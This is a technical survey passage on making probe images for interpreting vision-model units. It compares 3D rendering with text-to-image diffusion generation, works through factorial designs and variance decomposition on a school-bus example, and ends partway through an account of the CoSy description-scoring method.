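# Control and realism in probe images for vision models: rendering, text-to-image generation and combinations of the two

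## What a probe image has to do

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and computes an output such as a category label or the outlines of objects. Training sets the network's internal numbers, and no engineer assigns them meanings, so researchers study what the network has learned by showing it pictures and recording which of its parts respond, as physiologists do with an animal's visual cortex. A probe image is a picture made or chosen to test a claim about one of those parts.

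The two main ways to make a probe image are to render it from an explicit 3D scene with graphics software and to generate it from a written prompt with a text-to-image model. Hybrid methods combine these by guiding the text-to-image model with a conditioning map, such as a depth map taken from a rendered scene. Rendering gives exact control, but the images tend to look artificial. Generated images look natural but may not match the prompt. How much either defect matters depends on the claim being tested.

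### Units and their descriptions

A unit is a part of the network whose response to an image is a single number. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any scalar function of the input as a unit, which includes a single neuron, a channel of a convolutional network, and a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many features, only a few of them active at a time). A channel produces a grid of values, one per image region, so researchers first pool them into one number, for instance by averaging. Here f(x) denotes a unit's response to image x.

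A description is a phrase in ordinary language for what the unit responds to. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, it should approximate the function from an image x to the unit's response f(x), so it should indicate which images produce a strong response and which do not.

Most methods for finding descriptions start from the strong responses. The MILAN procedure, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), runs a photo collection through the network and keeps the 15 images with the highest f(x), each with a mask over the regions where the unit was active. It then searches for the phrase d that maximises

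log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where E is the set of masked images. The first term is high when a person would be likely to use d for those regions. The second marks down phrases that people would use for almost any unit. Other methods differ in the machinery. Network Dissection, an early one that *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) surveys, can only choose among concepts for which someone has already annotated images in detail. A recent pipeline in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a language model captions of image patches, each with an activation score from 0 to 10, and asks it for an explanation.

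### What the strongest photographs leave open

Suppose that the 15 photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show American school buses, and a labelling method returns "school buses". The buses are all yellow, as a guideline from the US road-safety agency recommends (NHTSA, 2009), and the photographs all happen to show them from the side. The unit may respond to school buses, to yellow objects or to long vehicles seen from the side, and the photographs fit all three explanations.

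Descriptions are usually scored by showing raters the images that activate a unit most strongly and asking whether the phrase applies. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, the share of highly activating images that contain the concept. It cannot distinguish between "school bus", "yellow object" and "long vehicle from the side", which would each score 15 out of 15. In their example, a unit that responds to pets is tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall. A score that also counts the animals to which the unit did not respond gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5. This score is the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

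So weak responses are informative too, and looking further down the ranking helps somewhat. Photographs of lemons and taxis can show whether yellow alone is enough. But a taxi differs from a bus in category, size, shape and usually surroundings, so if the unit responds weakly to a taxi, it may still be responding to any long yellow object rather than to school buses specifically. The collection may not include a photograph that would distinguish these possibilities, such as one of a school bus that is blue but otherwise like the others.

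Photographers' habits further limit what image datasets contain. Forward-facing views dominate, and *Objaverse* (2022) notes that few people would crouch on the floor behind a television to photograph it. People also tend to centre the subject, a habit that carries over into classification datasets, according to *Corner Cases* (2025). *OOWL500* (2021) reports that images with "poor" lighting and "improper" views are hard to collect from the web in quantity. Each habit correlates one property of a scene with another. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the general problem that dataset examples do not separate the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely correlate with those causes. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) accordingly regard automatic labelling methods as useful almost exclusively for generating hypotheses.

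### Images that would separate the readings

A factor is one property of a scene that can vary, such as viewpoint, size, colour, lighting or background. A factor matters to a unit if changing it alone changes f(x). For the school-bus unit, three factors are in question, each with two values, so there are eight kinds of image.

| Probe image | If "school bus" is right | If "yellow object" is right | If "long vehicle, side-on" is right |
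|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow school bus, from the side | high | high | high |
| Yellow school bus, head-on | high | high | low |
| Blue school bus, from the side | high | low | high |
| Blue school bus, head-on | high | low | low |
| Yellow lorry, from the side | low | high | high |
| Yellow taxi, head-on | low | high | low |
| White lorry, from the side | low | low | high |
| White van, head-on | low | low | low |

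The photographs that activate the unit most strongly all come from the top row of the table, where the three descriptions make the same prediction. The blue bus from the side distinguishes "yellow object" from the other two descriptions, and the yellow bus head-on does the same for "long vehicle". The whole table is still worth filling in, because a unit may respond only to a combination of factors. A unit that responds only to long yellow vehicles would give a high value for the yellow bus and the yellow lorry from the side and a low value everywhere else, a pattern that none of the three descriptions predicts. The effect of colour is the average of f(yellow) − f(not yellow) over the four pairs of rows that match in the other two factors. If that difference is large in some pairs and near zero in others, colour matters only in combination with other factors. The unit may also be responding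 to the lettering on the bus, which can be tested with one more image of a yellow school bus without the words.

Many factors have more than two values. A natural way to record a unit's response to such a factor is a tuning curve, which plots the response against that factor while the others stay fixed. The idea comes from neuroscience. *The Computational Lens* (2023) introduces it with the example of plotting the firing rate of neurons in the primary visual cortex against the angle of a visual stimulus. For the bus, one could turn the vehicle in ten-degree steps from head-on to side-on. A unit that responds to school buses should give a fairly flat curve, and one that responds to long vehicles should give a rising curve.

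But a colour unit could also produce a rising curve, because a yellow bus shows more yellow from the side than from the front. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to move the camera to keep the yellow area constant, or repeat the curve with a blue bus.

### How a renderer makes an image

A renderer is a program that simulates a camera in a described scene. It produces an image x = R(θ), where θ is the complete list of scene parameters. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) sorts these parameters into five groups: mesh vertices, texture images, a background image, camera parameters and lighting parameters.

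The steps, as Tewari, Fried and colleagues (2020), in *State of the Art on Neural Rendering*, describe them, run as follows.

1. A mesh, usually of triangles, gives the shape of each object by the 3D positions of its corners.
2. A material model gives, for each point of a surface, how much of the light arriving from one direction leaves in another. A texture map varies this across the surface, so that the side of the bus can be yellow and its trim black.
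3. Light sources and a camera take their places in the same coordinates.
4. The program works out the colour of each pixel. In rasterisation it projects the triangles onto the image plane; in ray tracing it follows rays backwards from the pixels into the scene and onwards through reflections and refractions.

Rendering is based on the rendering equation, which gives the light leaving a surface point in a given direction. This is the light the surface emits in that direction plus the sum, over all incoming directions, of the arriving light times the reflectance times the cosine of the angle between the incoming direction and the surface normal. The arriving light comes mostly from other surfaces, so the unknown appears on both sides of the equation, and renderers approximate the solution by sampling light paths or by stopping after one or two bounces.

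θ is useful for probing because it has a separate entry for nearly everything an experimenter might want to vary. Painting the bus blue means replacing one texture, and turning it means multiplying its vertices by a rotation matrix. Every other number stays the same, and all the values are on record because someone entered them. But the experimenter controls the scene, and the laws of optics then determine the pixels, so a blue bus also reflects bluish light onto the road beside it. Someone also has to supply a good mesh and good textures for the bus, because without them the scene will look poor, however exactly θ describes it.

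### How a text-to-image diffusion model makes an image

Most probe images made from prompts come from diffusion models. During training, such a model receives captioned images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. Generation runs this process in reverse, as *Diffusion Mental Averages* (Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, 2026) describes.

1. A text encoder, itself a trained network, turns the prompt into a set of vectors c.
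2. The seed, an integer, starts a random-number generator that fills a grid z_T with Gaussian noise. The grid is a latent, a compressed stand-in for an image.
3. At each step t the network takes the current latent z_t and the prompt vectors c and predicts the noise ε in that latent. A common update rule first estimates the clean latent, ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t, and then puts back a smaller dose of noise: z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε. The schedule α_t rises from near 0 to 1 as the steps proceed. Early steps settle the coarse layout, later ones the detail.
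4. A decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

Most systems also apply guidance. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program amplifies the difference by a chosen factor. A larger factor makes the picture match the prompt more closely and makes pictures from different seeds more alike.

We can write text-to-image generation as x = G(prompt, seed). With the same model and settings, the same prompt and seed give the same image, so G is as repeatable as R. But G has no separate input for the angle of the bus. The prompt can ask for a side view, and in *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) vary their probe images this way with the template "A realistic photo of a {concept}, {angle}, {lighting}". However, the words act through c, which enters every denoising step and can affect any part of the picture. The seed and the model's training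 determine whatever the prompt doesn't specify. Some recent systems, such as *Lens* (2026), include a module that rewrites the user's request into a longer, more detailed prompt before the generator receives it. An experimenter using such a system should keep the rewritten text, since the generator made the image from that text.

### Four virtues and three ways to fail

Control, ground truth, realism and diversity are different things that one might want from probe images, but people often confuse them. Control is the ability to set one factor to a chosen value without changing the others. Ground truth is knowledge of an image's actual factor values, either because its maker set them or because someone measured them. Realism is likeness to photographs. Diversity is the range of objects, settings and appearances that a set of images covers.

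Control, ground truth, realism and diversity can each occur without the others. An unmarked slider that stretches a cartoon bus gives control, but the bus's length at each setting is unknown. A crude render with a parameter file but no scene file has full ground truth, but nothing in it can be changed. A single photo of a bus from the web is realistic, but its camera angle is unknown, and *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) points out that human annotators find exact angles hard to label. A set of children's drawings of buses offers only diversity.

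More control in a test can also mean less diversity. A tuning curve is measured by varying one factor and holding the rest fixed. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, instead compare a set of images that have an attribute with a set that lack it, and deliberately let everything else vary within each set. This guards against a result that holds only for, say, one particular bus on one particular road, but it isolates the attribute only if the other factors vary in the same way in both sets.

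The domain gap is the difference between a unit's response to synthetic images and its response to photographs of the same content. It depends on the unit, so a person can't judge its size from how realistic an image looks. A gap of constant size does little harm because it shifts the unit's tuning curve up or down without changing its shape. But if synthetic images lowered the response more for blue school buses than for yellow ones, the unit would appear to prefer yellow. Checking for this requires photographs of blue school buses, and the synthetic images were made because such photographs are scarce.

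Prompt adherence is how often a generated image contains what its prompt specifies. It fails when a prompt for a blue school bus produces a yellow one. Factor leakage is an unrequested change in one factor when the experimenter changes the prompt or map to alter another. For example, a prompt edited to make the bus blue might also turn it to face the camera or make it a city coach.

Such errors may not cancel out over many images. A generator learns from photographs in which school buses are yellow, so it may draw a yellow bus when prompted for a blue one. If the unit responds to yellow, it will respond strongly to these images, and an experimenter who trusts the prompts will wrongly conclude that colour makes no difference and that the unit responds to school buses.

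## The case for rendered images

The case for rendering starts from an argument that predates the vision networks it is now applied to. Physiologists who record from the visual cortex have long disagreed about whether to show animals simple artificial patterns, such as bars and gratings, or pictures of natural scenes.

### Bars and gratings against photographs

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two papers back to back that took opposing positions on using natural stimuli to study vision. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) argued for natural stimuli on the grounds that neuroscientists ultimately want to explain how circuits process the stimuli an animal actually meets, and that most existing ideas about sensory processing came from simple patterns that vary in a few parameters. They called natural stimuli "vital" for further progress.

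An experiment from the same year supports them. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) used responses to natural images to identify each neuron's preferred visual feature, then measured the neuron's sensitivity to that feature in natural and random images. Complex cells, which respond to an edge or bar anywhere within a small region, were more sensitive in natural images, but simple cells, for which the exact position matters, were not. Testing with random images alone would therefore have underestimated how sensitive complex cells are in natural images.

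Rust and Movshon (2005) took the opposite side in *In praise of artifice*, objecting that the features of natural images are correlated. As with the school-bus photographs, the experimenter can't tell which of the correlated features made the neuron fire. Statistical methods can correct for these correlations, but applying them to a system of unknown structure requires assuming the form of the computation the experimenter is trying to discover.

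Rust and Movshon also cited the history of research on the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. The standard model of the 1980s, which passed the image through one or two linear filters and then a threshold, turned out to be incomplete. A neuron's response also depends, for example, on the overall contrast, on what the animal saw shortly before, and on patterns outside the region the neuron directly responds to. Researchers found all of these mechanisms with artificial stimuli, not natural ones.

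The models built this way predict responses to natural scenes rather badly, which defenders of natural stimuli could raise as an objection. Rust and Movshon answered that the published tests had used models without the later additions, so the failures did not show that using gratings had been a mistake. They accepted natural images as the benchmark a finished model must pass. But failing the benchmark doesn't show which mechanism a model is missing, and the experimenter has to go back to stimuli designed to test particular hypotheses.

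They conceded that natural images may be the best or even the only way to begin studying neurons with complex properties in higher visual areas. This is important for vision models because a unit that someone wants to describe as "school bus" has more in common with those neurons than with a simple cell.

The two camps were closer than the titles suggest, since they shared a goal but disagreed about how to reach it. Dan and Rust both co-wrote *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a review from the previous month. The review defines the common goal as predicting responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones.

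A vision model can predict human responses to a large collection of photographs and still fail to reproduce a specific visual effect, as Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019) show in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*. They fitted a model of early vision to a database in which people rated how visible various distortions were on photographs, and the model predicted the ratings well. Then they tested it with gratings. To a human observer, a fine pattern is harder to see on a fine background than on a coarse one, because similar patterns mask each other. In the fitted model, the coarse background suppressed the response to the fine pattern just as much as the fine background did. The database contained no images that isolated this effect, so fitting the model to it did not ensure that the model would reproduce the effect.

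Martinez-Garcia and colleagues then allowed units tuned to different scales to interact and adjusted the strengths of these interactions by hand until the response curves had the right shape. The corrected model predicted the ratings about as well as the old one, so a few gratings had revealed an error that the photographs could not. This is one effect in one model, and the correction follows a qualitative trend rather than measured thresholds, so the result doesn't show how often large image collections fail to reveal such errors. The paper recommends alternating between natural images for the main trends and artificial ones for specific mechanisms.

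*Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* (Victor, 2026) explains when artificial patterns are enough. If a neuron's response to a sum of patterns equals the sum of its responses to each, then its responses to a complete set of basic patterns, such as gratings, determine its response to every possible image. This assumption is no longer useful in practice more than one synapse from the sensory periphery. A highly selective neuron doesn't respond to most gratings. Random noise can in principle produce any image, but any particular image is too rare to appear in practice. Natural images are a faster way to find stimuli that make such a neuron respond.

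Victor nevertheless thinks the gap between the two kinds of stimulus reflects incomplete mathematics more than a real divide. For example, the power of natural images falls off with spatial frequency f as 1/f². Anyone who steps forward into a natural scene sees another natural scene, so the statistics cannot depend on scale, and only a 1/f² spectrum has that property. Computer-generated images fall between the two kinds, because the rules that produce them are simpler than nature's. Victor's examples are synthetic textures and images from neural networks, but a rendered scene also fits the description well. It contains whole objects, shadows and occlusion that a selective unit may respond to, and the experimenter still sets each factor.

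Working with a vision model also avoids two difficulties that physiologists face. Neurons respond noisily, and an animal can look at only so many pictures in a session. A trained network normally gives the same f(x) each time it processes x, and it can process hundreds of thousands of images in a day, which makes much larger experiments practical.

### Crossing every factor with every other

A factorial design combines the values of several factors so that each value of one appears with each value of the others. The eight-row table for the school-bus unit is a small example. Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023), in *PUG*, made a large one with the Unreal Engine, a program for building video games. Their PUG: Animals dataset crosses 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera orientations:

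70 × 64 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 215,040 images.

Rendering an image of 512 by 512 pixels takes about one second on one graphics processor. The team used 64 processors and finished in about an hour.

Rendering every combination keeps the factors balanced. Each background appears in 3,360 images, with the same mix of animals, sizes, textures and cameras as every other background. If a unit's average response is higher for one background than for another, it can't be because one background appeared with more elephants. Every image also counts towards the average for every factor, so a single set of images measures all five effects. Having every combination also lets the experimenter check for interactions, such as a background that matters for penguins but not for cats. Bordes and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises an elephant on a road but fails on the same elephant in a museum.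 Because both images use the same 3D model of the elephant, the change of background must have caused the failure.

With k factors of two values each, the number of combinations is 2^k, which grows fast. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) uses fractional factorial designs from statistics, which test only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. Five factors then take 8 images instead of 32. In this eight-image design, each main effect cannot be separated from the interaction of at least one pair of other factors, although Sarkar describes the main effects as unconfounded.

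A half-size version of the school-bus table could mislead an experimenter. It might keep four rows: the yellow bus from the side, the blue bus head-on, the yellow taxi head-on and the white lorry from the side. Each value of each factor appears twice, so the selection seems fair. Suppose a unit gives 1 for long yellow vehicles seen from the side and 0 for everything else. Its responses to the four rows would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The buses would average 0.5 and the other vehicles 0, so the experimenter would conclude that being a bus matters. In the full table, the yellow lorry from the side also gives 1, so buses and other vehicles both average 0.25 and the effect of category disappears.

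Factor leakage undermines any factorial design, as Sarkar showed with a program that draws coloured shapes. In one version, drawing style leaked into size, making rough shapes 30% larger and sketchy ones 21% smaller. Sarkar measured each factor's influence on a model's error with an F-statistic, which compares the error's variation between the factor's values with its variation within them. The leak raised the F for style from 2.4 to 7.1 and lowered the F for size from 11.4 to 3.6. Someone unaware of the leak would have attributed an effect of size to style. A renderer avoids this leak because it sets size and surface texture separately.

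### What PUG measured

Bordes and colleagues controlled the training images as well as the test images. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, on animals in front of 50 of the backgrounds and tested it on animals in front of the other 14. Its accuracy was more than 99% on the training images and 80% on the test images. When they trained it with only 30 backgrounds, accuracy on the rest fell much further.

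They then showed the network some of the animals in front of every background, so that the test contained new combinations but no new backgrounds. Surprisingly, this lowered accuracy. The same change helped with textures once at least ten animals had appeared in every texture. A network trained on medium animals did well on small and large ones, but one trained only on small animals did worse on bigger ones. So even within one architecture, what the network learns about one factor is a poor guide to what it learns about another.

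A second experiment concerned equivariance, which here means that the same change to a scene moves the model's output in the same direction whatever the object is. A model's embedding is the vector it computes for a whole image. Take the embedding of a penguin in a restaurant, subtract the embedding of the same penguin in a village square, and call the difference vᵢ. Do the same with a cat to get vⱼ. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two differences,

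sim(vᵢ, vⱼ) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖),

averaged over pairs of images and over all changes of background. It is 1 if the differences are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Across nine models trained on images and text, the average regularity of differences between image embeddings was 0.78 for background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. Differences between the embeddings of matching captions were more regular, especially for texture and size (0.87 for background, 0.81 for texture and 0.71 for size). Image differences and caption differences were barely aligned (0.22, 0.07 and 0.04, in the same order).

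The 0.06 for size means that enlarging a penguin moves its embedding in a different direction from enlarging a cat, not that the models ignore size. In probing, a background effect measured with one animal therefore has a fair chance of holding for another, but a tuning curve for size should be repeated with several objects.

A second dataset, PUG: ImageNet, serves to test existing classifiers. It has 88,328 images of 724 3D objects from 151 categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which many vision models train. A full crossing of its factors would take about 6.6 billion images, so Bordes and colleagues varied one factor at a time. Some of their accuracy figures, in per cent:

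| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera yaw | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 84.3 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

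ViT-Base does slightly better than Swin on photographs but worse on every rendered factor. Across all the models Bordes and colleagues tested, accuracy on photographs had no significant correlation with accuracy on the renders. The table is useful for comparing models within a column, because the drop from the first column to the others mixes the effect of the factor with the domain gap. The table can't show interactions between factors, since only one varies at a time.

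*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the 6.6-billion-image problem by sampling. It varies nine continuous factors of camera, light and background together and renders 5,000 images of each object. The sampling method divides each factor's range into 5,000 slices and uses every slice once. The paper then fits a regression that predicts a classifier's margin from the nine values. The margin is the classifier's score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other. To study a single unit, one could fit the regression to f(x) instead of the margin.

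Camera distance and camera elevation were among the three strongest predictors in all 20 classifiers tested. The margin fell steeply at extreme high and low elevations. Lighting had relatively little influence, although it gives the lowest accuracies in the PUG table. The two studies use different measures, but their results probably also differ because of the ranges they chose for each factor. How much one factor matters to a unit compared with another always depends on those ranges. For example, light will matter a lot if an experimenter includes very dark scenes.

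### Dividing up the variation

Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, gave a simple way to divide the variation in a network's responses among the factors behind it. For a single unit and N factors, it reads

f(θ) − m = f₁(θ₁) + … + f_N(θ_N) + Δ(θ).

Here m is the average response over all the images. The term f_k(t) is the average over the images in which factor k has the value t, minus m. Δ is what remains, the part of the response that depends on particular combinations. When the set contains every combination, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

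var(f) = var(f₁) + … + var(f_N) + var(Δ).

Dividing each variance by var(f) gives each factor's share. In an ordinary photograph collection the factors are correlated, so the variances don't add up in this way and the shares have no clear meaning.

Aubry and Russell applied the method to whole layers. They rendered 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, between 191 and 1,261 models of each, and passed the images through three networks. Across the last three layers they studied in AlexNet, an early object classifier, the share due to viewpoint (rotation, position and scale) fell from 26.4% to 19.4% to 15.6%. The share due to style (which particular chair or car it was) rose from 28.2% to 40.3% to 49.4%, and the combination term shrank from 45.0% to 35.0%. Viewpoint therefore matters less in later layers, and viewpoint and style act more independently.

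Aubry and Russell also compared AlexNet with a network of the same architecture trained to recognise places instead of objects. Background colour accounted for 35.1% of the variation in the last layer of the places network and 14.4% in AlexNet. They suggest that colour is a better clue to the type of scene than to the type of object.

To check whether the use of renders had distorted these results, the study repeated the viewpoint analysis on ETH-80, a set of photographs of 80 objects from 41 angles each. The share of rotation in AlexNet fell from 35.4% to 29.5%, and the share of style rose from 21.6% to 30.5%. The trend is the same but weaker, and the small number of objects limits the comparison. This limit is part of the argument for rendering, since the photographic set has 10 objects per category, against hundreds of 3D models.

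### The school bus as a grid

To test the school-bus unit, the experimenter can render one 3D bus in three colours and at several angles from head-on to side-on. Here are some invented responses.

| Colour of the bus | 0° (head-on) | 30° | 60° | 90° (side-on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The overall average is 3. The colours average 7, 1 and 1, which gives colour a variance of 8. The four angles average about 1.7, 2.3, 3.7 and 4.3, which gives angle a variance of 1.1. The total variance is 11.3, which leaves 2.2 for combinations of colour and angle. Colour therefore accounts for 70.6% of the total variance, angle for 9.8% and their combination for 19.6%.

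Colour has the largest share, but the combination term shows that colour alone does not explain the unit's response. The rows show that turning the bus changes the response only if the bus is yellow. A unit for school buses would have responded to the blue bus too, and a unit for long vehicles would have given rising curves in all three rows. The remaining possibilities are that the unit responds to the amount of yellow in the picture or to long yellow vehicles.

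Keeping the yellow area constant while the bus turns would decide between them. A renderer can record which pixels belong to the yellow panels. For example, *Controlled Synthetic Environments for Studying Mid-Level Vision* (Martin and Wallis, 2025) describes a pipeline in the free program Blender that saves an exact mask of each object with every image, along with the depth and surface orientation at each pixel. The experimenter can use such masks to check the yellow area at each camera position. If the response in the yellow row becomes flat, the unit was responding to the amount of yellow. If it still rises, the long shape matters, and testing a yellow lorry would show whether the vehicle has to be a bus.

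Moving the camera closer to the head-on bus also makes the bus taller in the picture. No camera position will keep the bus's area, height and length in the picture all constant as it turns, because the three are geometrically linked. A renderer lets the experimenter choose which of them to hold fixed, but the experimenter must still measure and account for the others.

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) used this approach to test whether vision models represent the direction from which a camera views a scene. The scenes contained a red and a blue sphere. For each camera position, the renderer solved for the focal length and camera orientation that kept the centres of both spheres on the same two pixels. The spheres' positions in the image therefore revealed nothing about the camera's direction, but their apparent sizes and shadows still did. To account for this, Ding trained one decoder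 on measurements of those sizes and shadows, and others on the internal features of eight vision models.

Near the camera positions used in training, the two kinds of decoder were equally accurate. Farther away, the average error of the decoder based on measurements rose to 63° (chance is 90°), while the decoders for seven of the eight models stayed within 6° to 8°. The features must therefore contain something more general than those measurements. Ding could make this comparison only because the exact camera positions were known. But when scanned household objects replaced the spheres, the pattern in the features differed from one pair of objects to the next, so a clean result on simple shapes may not hold for real objects.

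### Optimising the object itself

All these experiments start from an object that someone chose. With a differentiable renderer, researchers can search for one instead. The renderer computes both the picture and how each pixel would change if a corner of the mesh moved slightly. Combining this with the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the pixels gives the direction to move each corner to strengthen the response.

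In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) did this for model neurons of V4, an intermediate area of the monkey visual cortex. Each model neuron is a unit of a network that predicts a real neuron's response to an image.

1. The mesh starts as a flat sheet or a sphere against a uniform grey background, with a fixed camera and a light near it.
2. Control points cₖ on the surface pull the mesh into a new shape. Each corner v moves by Δv = Σₖ δₖ exp(−‖v − cₖ‖² / 2σₖ²), where δₖ is the direction and strength of the pull and σₖ is its reach. Neighbouring corners move together, which keeps the surface from breaking into spikes.
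3. The renderer draws the image I, and the program computes the loss L = −f(I) + λ₁L_lap + λ₂L_edge + λ₃L_area + λ₄L_arap.
4. An optimiser changes the δₖ and σₖ to lower L, and the cycle repeats.

The first term of the loss rewards a strong response. The others keep the mesh from crumpling, which can happen when the search optimises only for a strong response. L_lap penalises vertices that lie far from the average position of their neighbours. L_edge and L_area penalise unequal edge lengths and triangle areas. L_arap penalises edges that turn away from their original direction. The weights λ set how much each penalty counts.

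Elumalai and colleagues first tested the method on simulated cells with a known preferred pattern, which it recovered. They then applied it to V4 units and varied the pose and lighting of the finished shapes. One unit, 521, tolerated moderate rotations of its shape. When they moved the light around the front of the object, the unit responded most to light from near the front, somewhat towards the upper right. The curved form remained visible under almost every light, but the response was strong only for certain patterns of shading. Describing the unit's preference as "curved surface" would therefore omit its dependence on shading, which would be hard to discover from photographs because their lighting is fixed.

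The optimised shapes excited the units less than images generated for the same group of units by a diffusion model guided towards strong responses. Elumalai and colleagues attribute this to texture, because V4 neurons are thought to respond to texture as well as shape, and the pipeline optimises neither texture nor colour. The explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it by adding texture to the same shapes. The mesh penalties and fixed camera also limit which images are possible, which may account for some of the difference. Elumalai and colleagues also selected units whose preferred images already looked like shapes, so it is unclear how many other units the method would suit.

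### What rendering costs

Rendering depends on a supply of 3D objects. Bordes and colleagues bought some of theirs from a video-game marketplace and took others from Sketchfab, a website where artists share 3D models. Galella and colleagues selected 2,618 Sketchfab models by hand, covering 560 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Bordes and colleagues' PUG: ImageNet covers 151. The earlier pose experiments by Alcorn and colleagues used 30 objects, all from traffic-related categories.

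MAPS includes at least 80% of ImageNet's vehicles, furniture and musical instruments, but only about 13% of its mammals and 5 of its 118 dog breeds. In general, the more specific a category is, the less likely it is to have a usable 3D model. It is therefore easier to render probe images for a unit that responds to school buses than for one that responds to a single breed of terrier.

Even for the categories it includes, MAPS has a median of four 3D models each. An exact tuning curve from a single bus may reflect some peculiarity of that bus, such as the shape of its bonnet, and testing four buses only partly rules this out. Some of the models may also be poor. Galella and colleagues searched for camera, light and background settings under which a standard classifier would recognise each object, and found them for all 2,618, though five long objects, including a bullet train, needed a closer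 camera. This shows that every model is recognisable under some conditions, but a set of probe images should meet a higher standard.

An experimenter can also vary only what the program exposes. Sarkar notes that designed experiments in general cannot test a factor that nobody built into the generator. MAPS currently has no controls for surface texture, occlusion or other objects in the scene. If a unit responds to the lettering on school buses and the experimenter did not make the lettering removable, even a complete grid of colours and angles will not reveal this. Rust and Movshon's concession applies here, because photographs can suggest factors that nobody had considered.

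Backgrounds are a particular weakness. PUG: Animals places every animal in front of every background, including a penguin in a restaurant. This deliberately breaks the usual link between animal and habitat, so most of the pictures show an animal somewhere it doesn't belong. A unit that responds to penguins on ice would appear weak when averaged over the 64 backgrounds, though the individual combinations would reveal the preference if ice is among them. MAPS uses a plain colour as the background, so there is no setting to vary, and a school bus appears without a road or houses. If a unit responds to the bus only in a street scene, its response will be low in every cell of the grid, and the experimenter can't learn how colour or angle affects it without modelling a street.

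## The case for text-to-image models

A text-to-image model doesn't need a library of 3D objects, so an experimenter who wants a picture of a rare dog breed only has to type its name. The model also generates the street around a school bus, which a rendered image may lack, because it learned from photographs of buses on streets.

The larger advantage is that a unit's description can be used directly as the generator's prompt. Recent labelling methods can return almost any phrase. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu et al., 2026), for instance, describes units of image classifiers as "curly dense coat" and "bristles of various colors". A diffusion model can draw both, while 3D models of them are unlikely to be available and photograph collections rarely carry such labels. Each new seed gives a different dog or brush in a different setting, so the result depends less on the peculiarities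 of one object.

Prompts and edits can also produce scenes that photographers rarely or never encounter. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe tests that put antelope horns on a horse and compare a bow tie on a pet with one on a child. A renderer could make these images too, but someone would first have to build a 3D model of the horns.

### Scoring a description with CoSy

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses generated images to score unit descriptions from other methods. It assumes that a good description names an input that strongly activates the unit, and tests for this in three steps.

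1. The description goes into a prompt, usually "realistic photo of a close up of [description]". Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available diffusion model, draws m = 50 images from it, each starting from different noise.
2. The network processes these images and a control set of n photographs of the kinds of thing it learned in training. For an ImageNet model, these are the ImageNet validation photographs. If the unit is a channel, the program averages its grid of values. The result is a list of responses b₁, …, b_m to the generated images and a list a₁, …, a_n to the controls.
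3. A scoring function compares the two lists.

Kopf and colleagues use two scoring functions. The first is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC:

AUC = (1 / nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢ < bⱼ].

The bracket counts 1 if the generated image gives the higher response and 0 if it does not, so the AUC is the share of all pairs in which the generated image wins. A score of 1 means that every generated image beats every control photograph, and 0.5 is what chance would give. The second function is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

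MAD = (b̄ − ā) / s, where s = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) ).

The MAD is the difference between the average responses to the generated images and to the control photographs, divided by the controls' standard deviation s. Suppose that three control photographs give responses of 1, 2 and 6 and two generated images give 4 and 7. The generated image gives the higher response in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The averages are 3 and 5.5 and s is 2.65, so the MAD is 0.94. The AUC depends only on the order of the responses, so it is robust to a few extreme values. The MAD also measures how strong the preference is.

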